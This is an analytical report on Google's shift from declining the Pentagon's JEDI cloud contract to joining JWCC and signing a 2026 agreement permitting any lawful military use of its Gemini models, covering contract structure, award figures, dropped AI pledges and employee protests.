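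The inspectors did speak to the people who had compared the bids and chosen Microsoft, and all of them denied being pressured. White House staff did not know who most of them were, which makes direct interference unlikely. Mattis said that he did not recall Trump's words about JEDI and had not felt "one ounce of pressure". Snodgrass stood by his story, which the inspectors could neither confirm nor disprove. They also concluded that Norquist did not know which company would win when he let the procurement go ahead.

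This is fairly good evidence that the evaluators made their own choice. It is much weaker evidence about what passed between the White House and the Pentagon's leaders, and Breaking Defense (2020) found what the report left out as remarkable as what it included. The headline of Bloomberg Law's *Pentagon Watchdog Clears Microsoft’s Cloud Win Over Amazon* (2020) overstated the finding, because the inspectors expressly declined to judge whether Microsoft deserved to beat Amazon.

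Senator Charles Grassley (2021) later accused the inspectors of the opposite failing, playing down favouritism towards Amazon. In April 2017, Sally Donnelly, an adviser to Mattis whose consultancy had worked for Amazon, was asked whether Mattis should take a call from Bezos. She replied in an email that called Bezos "the genius of our age", and Grassley's staff complained that the inspectors had left this reply out. If so, the inspectors omitted relevant evidence of her views. But she wrote the email five months before the JEDI procurement began, some of the staff's other allegations relied on letters from Oracle, and Amazon did not win the contract.

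### Cancellation, and whether Google's absence mattered

In April 2021 a court ruling allowed Amazon to pursue its claim of political influence, without deciding whether it was true. The Pentagon now faced a longer case, and on 6 July 2021 it cancelled JEDI. CSIS's *The Pentagon Issues Order 66 to Terminate JEDI* gives the prospect of further delay as a reason, but argues that changes in technology mattered more. The Air Force had built a system that used several clouds, and the intelligence agencies were moving from a single supplier to several. Both weakened the Pentagon's claim that it needed one company to make its systems work together.

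Google's absence probably did not change who won, since it was further behind on security approvals than either finalist. Oracle told the appeals court that the Pentagon had known only Amazon and Microsoft could meet Gate 1.2 when bids were due. The judges did not decide whether that was true, and Google, with its Moderate certification, may also have been able to meet the gate. If Google had passed, it would have had as much time as the others to improve its proposal, but there is no public evidence that it would have beaten Microsoft.

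Google's decision did not cause the cancellation either. Oracle had begun its challenge two months before Google dropped out, and the case that stopped JEDI was about Amazon, Microsoft and Trump.

Google might have made more difference as a plaintiff. A company that met Gate 1.2 and, like Google, wanted part of a shared contract could have claimed the harm that Oracle failed to prove. A win might have forced the Pentagon to abandon the single award as early as 2019, because a department lawyer told the inspectors that two of the other three exceptions did not apply and that agencies rarely used the last. But Google would have had to sue the Pentagon while trying to repair relations after Maven, and nothing suggests that it considered it.

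The cancellation gave Google another chance. The Pentagon planned to use several suppliers for JEDI's replacement, JWCC, and said it would consider Google, Oracle and IBM as well as Amazon and Microsoft.

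## Why did Google join the next Pentagon cloud contract?

Google kept selling to the Pentagon after it decided not to bid for JEDI, but it took smaller jobs that were easier to reconcile with its AI Principles. In May 2020 it won a seven-figure contract from the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology. Google agreed to build a console from which the unit could manage programs running on Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds, according to a Defense One article republished by SatNews.

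Mike Daniels, who ran Google Cloud's government sales, hoped this contract would lead to work across the department. He also thought other governments would see the Pentagon's business as a sign that they could trust Google. From 2020, Google helped the Air Force with aircraft maintenance and pilot training, and the Navy with predicting when ships and buildings would need repair. *Google Wants to Work With the Pentagon Again, Despite Employee Concerns* (Arreortua, 2021) describes these deals in its summary of a New York Times report.

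Each of these jobs had a stated purpose, so Google could check it against its rules before signing. JWCC, like JEDI, was a general cloud contract, so Google could not know in advance what the military would use it for.

### How Google entered the competition

When the Pentagon cancelled JEDI in July 2021, it named only Amazon and Microsoft as capable of meeting its needs, though it promised to consider others. Its chief information officer, John Sherman, said both companies would probably get some of the new work (Copp and O'Brien, 2022, *Pentagon splits $9 billion cloud computer network contract between 4 firms*). Google therefore had to persuade the Pentagon that it was capable too.

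Google worked hard to win the contract. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, met Pentagon and Air Force officials on 2 November 2021, according to Arreortua. The New York Times reported that his unit had declared the proposal a "Code Yellow", a priority status that let it pull engineers onto the project.

Michael Brown, the director of the Defense Innovation Unit, thought Google's managers were better prepared for a staff revolt than in 2018, when protesters caught them "flat-footed". *Google girds for battle against its employees over military contracts* (Carpenter, 2021) also quoted the Alphabet Workers Union, which had about 800 members and promised to fight the contract and "win again".

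At a staff meeting on 11 November, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, read out a question that had received almost 1,000 votes. According to the question, Google had stayed out of JEDI because of its Principles. It continued: "What changed? What is the bid about and why is it ok?" CNBC obtained a recording of the meeting and described it in *Google's Pursuit of Military Cloud Deal Was Among Top Issues*, an article carried by NBC DFW.

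Kurian replied that JWCC would have several suppliers, so "no single vendor has to do all the work". He said Google could help in many areas without conflicting with its Principles, and acknowledged that some employees would disagree. He did not mention the Code Yellow at the meeting. In a blog post that day, he suggested that the Pentagon might use JWCC for personnel records, recruitment and medical records, according to GovCon Wire's *Google Cloud Eyes Participation in DOD Enterprise Cloud Program*.

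This built on Aileen Black's 2018 argument, since using several suppliers could solve the problem she had seen in using only one. That explained why Google thought it could bid, but Google also had commercial reasons for wanting to. It was trying to catch up with Amazon and Microsoft in cloud computing, and Daniel Ives, an analyst at Wedbush Securities, told Copp and O'Brien that the Pentagon was the best reference customer a cloud company could have.

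### How JWCC works

The Pentagon awarded JWCC to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle on 7 December 2022. Each company received its own contract, and together they can sell up to $9 billion of services at unclassified, Secret and Top Secret levels. The Pentagon set aside no money when it signed the contracts, according to CRN's *AWS, Google, Microsoft, Oracle Winners In Pentagon JWCC Contract*. It guaranteed each company only $100,000, according to Fierce Network's *Pentagon's JWCC task orders top half a billion dollars*.

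A place on JWCC is therefore little more than permission to compete for orders. When a military office wants cloud services, it places a task order through the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which manages the contract. The four suppliers have to fight for individual orders, according to Bloomberg Government's *New Pentagon Cloud Program Will Eat Into Vendors’ Revenue*. DISA made an exception for the initial orders in March 2023, giving each company one worth up to $3.8 million.

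### Does the structure let Google choose its work?

Kurian's answer is correct at the bidding stage, because a company that dislikes an order can leave it to the other three. Suppliers do sometimes decline to bid. Amazon was the only recorded bidder for a $398 million order from the Missile Defense Agency, according to OrangeSlices AI's *AWS awarded $398M Missile Defense Agency (MDA) Cloud Environment Off-Premise Segment 2* (2026). Nobody has said why the others did not bid, and the agency may have wanted something that only Amazon could supply.

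But this choice is only useful if an order describes what the customer will do, and some orders are too broad for that. In June 2026 the Navy gave each of the four suppliers one task order to cover all its use of that supplier's cloud. DVIDS, the military's news service, reported that the Navy did this to buy faster and get volume discounts. Navy and Marine Corps offices can now get Google's services through that single order. Google could presumably have declined it, but only by giving up the whole department as a customer, including its hospitals and payroll.

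Google can see even less once a customer starts using its cloud. Any cloud company must measure how much computing and storage a customer uses to bill for it, and it can tell which services are running, but not whether a database lists spare parts or targets. The military also uses "air-gapped" sites, which have no connection to outside networks. Google employees with security clearances might learn more by maintaining such a site, but secrecy rules would stop them from telling colleagues who lack clearance. Before Kurian spoke, The New York Times had reported that Pentagon secrecy might keep Google from knowing exactly how the military used its technology.

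Classified work is a large part of JWCC. Pentagon official George Lamb said in 2025 that about half of the $2.7 billion in orders so far was for unclassified work, 30 percent for classified and "the remaining 10 percent" for Top Secret, according to MeriTalk (2025). Those shares add up to only 90 percent, so they are rough at best.

Kurian's answer did not address this lack of visibility, which had also been a problem with JEDI.

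### What Google has won

Google has earned little from JWCC. The Pentagon refused to tell Fierce Network how many orders each supplier had received. But in June 2026, *Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability*, a page by the federal contract tracking company Sweetspot, gave a breakdown by supplier of the money "obligated", meaning money the government has formally committed to spend.

| Supplier | Money obligated | Task orders |
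|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $390.2 million | 77 |
| Microsoft | $237.0 million | 79 |
| Oracle | $95.2 million | 20 |
| Google | $21.6 million | 14 |

Google had about 3 percent of the money and 7 percent of the orders. These figures call for some caution because officials have given far larger totals for JWCC as a whole. Perez's *DISA Reports Growth in JWCC Cloud Orders* gives a total of more than $3.9 billion. Most of the difference is probably money that the Pentagon expects to spend over the life of an order but has not yet committed. Google's share of that total is unknown, but it would have to be very different to change the ranking.

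Work for the Navy may improve Google's position. In December 2025 the Navy awarded competitive orders to Google and Oracle to set up "landing zones", prepared cloud environments into which naval offices can move their systems. *Department of the Navy Awards Cloud Computing Task Orders* (Gamboa and Nguyen, 2025) gave no values for these orders, and the Navy published none for the June 2026 orders either. Google also announced a $48 million contract with the Defense Logistics Agency, which runs the military's supply chain (Kelly, 2025, *Defense Logistics Agency selects Google Public Sector to modernize global supply chain*).

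Google has since obtained the certifications it said it lacked in 2018. According to Gamboa and Nguyen, by December 2025 DISA had approved Google at every level up to IL6 and for air-gapped sites in the field.

To replace JWCC, DISA asked on 8 September 2026 for offers on the JWCC Unified Cloud Marketplace Core, a ten-year, multiple-award contract with a ceiling of $21.6 billion. *DISA Seeks Offers for $21.6B JWCC UCM Core Cloud IDIQ* (Edwards, 2026) reported that the contract is open to any large US cloud provider and covers unclassified to Top Secret work, including in places with poor connections. DISA wants more suppliers than the current four, according to *Pentagon to solicit entrants for next giant cloud-service contract vehicle* (Wakeman, 2026). Offers were due on 6 October, and no award had been reported by early December.

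The new contract is as long as JEDI and has a similar reach, but the winners will share it.

### The pledge Google dropped

When Google joined JWCC, its Principles still ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that broke international norms. In 2021 Lucy Suchman, a professor at Lancaster University, predicted that Google would probably break that promise because so much money was at stake. Google removed the promise in February 2025, as Nolan (2026) recounted in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*.

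Google removed the pledge not to build weapons from its AI Principles more than two years after the JWCC award, so it did not need that change to join the contract. Kurian had told employees, though, that Google would choose work that met the Principles. Google can still turn down an order for a weapons system, but it no longer has a published rule that requires it to.

Google's military AI work then grew quickly. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to develop AI for military use. Google's contract was for prototypes "across warfighting and enterprise domains", according to HigherGov's *HQ08832590013*. The Pentagon initially committed just under $2 million to it.

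The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes contract documents that the outlet obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. Under its agreement, Google would brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI and run seminars on using AI responsibly. In return, it would receive briefings on military operations. This is much closer cooperation than renting out servers, and it gives Google more opportunity to learn what the Pentagon wants.

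In December 2025 the Pentagon chose a version of Gemini, Google's main AI model, as the first system on GenAI.mil, a platform for its three million civilian and military staff. Google Cloud said staff could use it for unclassified office work, such as summarising policy handbooks and drafting emails. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said it would also help the military analyse video and imagery quickly (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Picks Google AI Platform for Its Millions of Employees*, 2025), which is similar to the drone video analysis that had caused the revolt over Maven.

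### The 2026 agreement on classified use

On 27 April 2026, about 600 Google employees sent Pichai a letter asking him to refuse classified work with the company's AI. They argued that refusal was the only way to ensure Google avoided harm, because the military could otherwise misuse the technology without Google's "knowledge or the power to stop them". The next day The Information, a technology news site, reported that Google had signed an agreement letting the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful government purpose".

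According to a Reuters summary in The Jerusalem Post, the two sides agreed that the system "should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States, or for autonomous weapons that lack proper human control. Google has no right to veto the government's lawful operational decisions, and it must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. These details came from a single anonymous source, but a Pentagon official confirmed the "lawful use" wording to the Washington Examiner.

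The agreement does not appear to run through JWCC. Google's government sales unit told The Information that the agreement amended an existing contract, and eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* (2026) identified that contract as the $200 million one from 2025. The CDAO (2025) awarded that contract under its own buying authority, whereas DISA runs JWCC. No public document rules out the possibility that the military will buy the computing for Gemini through JWCC.

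Kurian's assurance about JWCC therefore does not cover Google's most contentious military work. Google has agreed in advance to any lawful use of Gemini by the Pentagon, so it cannot accept or refuse each order separately. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including Google, to put AI on classified networks, including some above Secret level, according to the *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) from Senator Warren's office. Having several suppliers makes it easier for Google to refuse a job, but also easier for the Pentagon to manage without a company that refuses.

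Anthropic would not allow classified use of its services without a contractual ban on domestic spying and autonomous weapons, so Hegseth labelled it a "supply chain risk" and barred the government from using them. A federal judge overturned that decision in August 2026, according to The Intercept, but Google had signed four months earlier, while Hegseth's ban was in force. Google can still withdraw from particular projects, as it did in February when it left the drone-swarm competition, but refusing the Pentagon's standard terms was a much bigger risk.

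### Google's defence and its critics

A Google spokesperson told the Washington Examiner that the company supports work such as logistics, cybersecurity, translation and fleet maintenance (*Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, 2026). The spokesperson called giving the Pentagon access to Google's commercial models on standard terms "a responsible approach to supporting national security", and repeated that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Pentagon officials say they want to do neither, but they will not let a private company have the final say.

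The Pentagon's position rests on a reasonable principle, which Microsoft's Brad Smith also defended in 2018, that elected governments should decide how to defend a country, not suppliers. Google's examples of harmless work are less persuasive because they describe what Google hopes the military will do with Gemini, while the agreement permits any lawful use.

Critics focus on the word "should". Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee that the military would not use its models for certain kinds of domestic surveillance, and that Google's had no such guarantee. He also read the clause on safety filters as requiring Google to remove any safeguard that blocked a lawful use. Legal experts pointed out that the government can lawfully buy personal data from brokers and have AI analyse it, so limiting the models to "lawful" use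 would still allow something close to mass surveillance.

Bullock acknowledged that his comparison was weakened because OpenAI had published only a small part of its contract, and other clauses could undermine its assurances. The Intercept's documents are also inconclusive. OpenAI's include a section on "System Oversight" that is entirely blacked out. Google's have no such section, but the government had not yet released the document on Google's classified work.

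Judging by the public terms, the critics have the better argument about enforcement. Google has stated a limit, but it has given up the right to veto uses and agreed to change the filters that might have blocked them. Autonomous weapons are a less immediate worry. A Google DeepMind researcher who opposed the deal told Nolan that models like Gemini are too large and slow to run inside a drone, but he feared that the terms would set a precedent for more capable systems.

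### The staff response

The letter gathered about 1,000 signatures, a quarter as many as the one against Maven, even though Google's workforce had grown. Laura Nolan, who had resigned over Maven, said that layoffs had weakened employees and that Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists they had used to organise. The DeepMind researcher said that many colleagues did not know about the agreement because Google had never clearly told them.

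Some opponents left instead. A Google director left over the military contracts in June, according to Collins's *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (2026). In *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (July 2026), Turner described trying to stop the deal from the inside, including over lunch with Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior scientists. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had joined DeepMind to work on electricity grids, resigned in October. She told Biddle that she could not stay at a company that was going to help kill people (*Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, 2026). The BBC spoke to several others at DeepMind who had resigned or were about to, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026).

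In 2018 Google had responded to its employees by letting the Maven contract lapse and writing the Principles. This time it told them in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military and would continue to.
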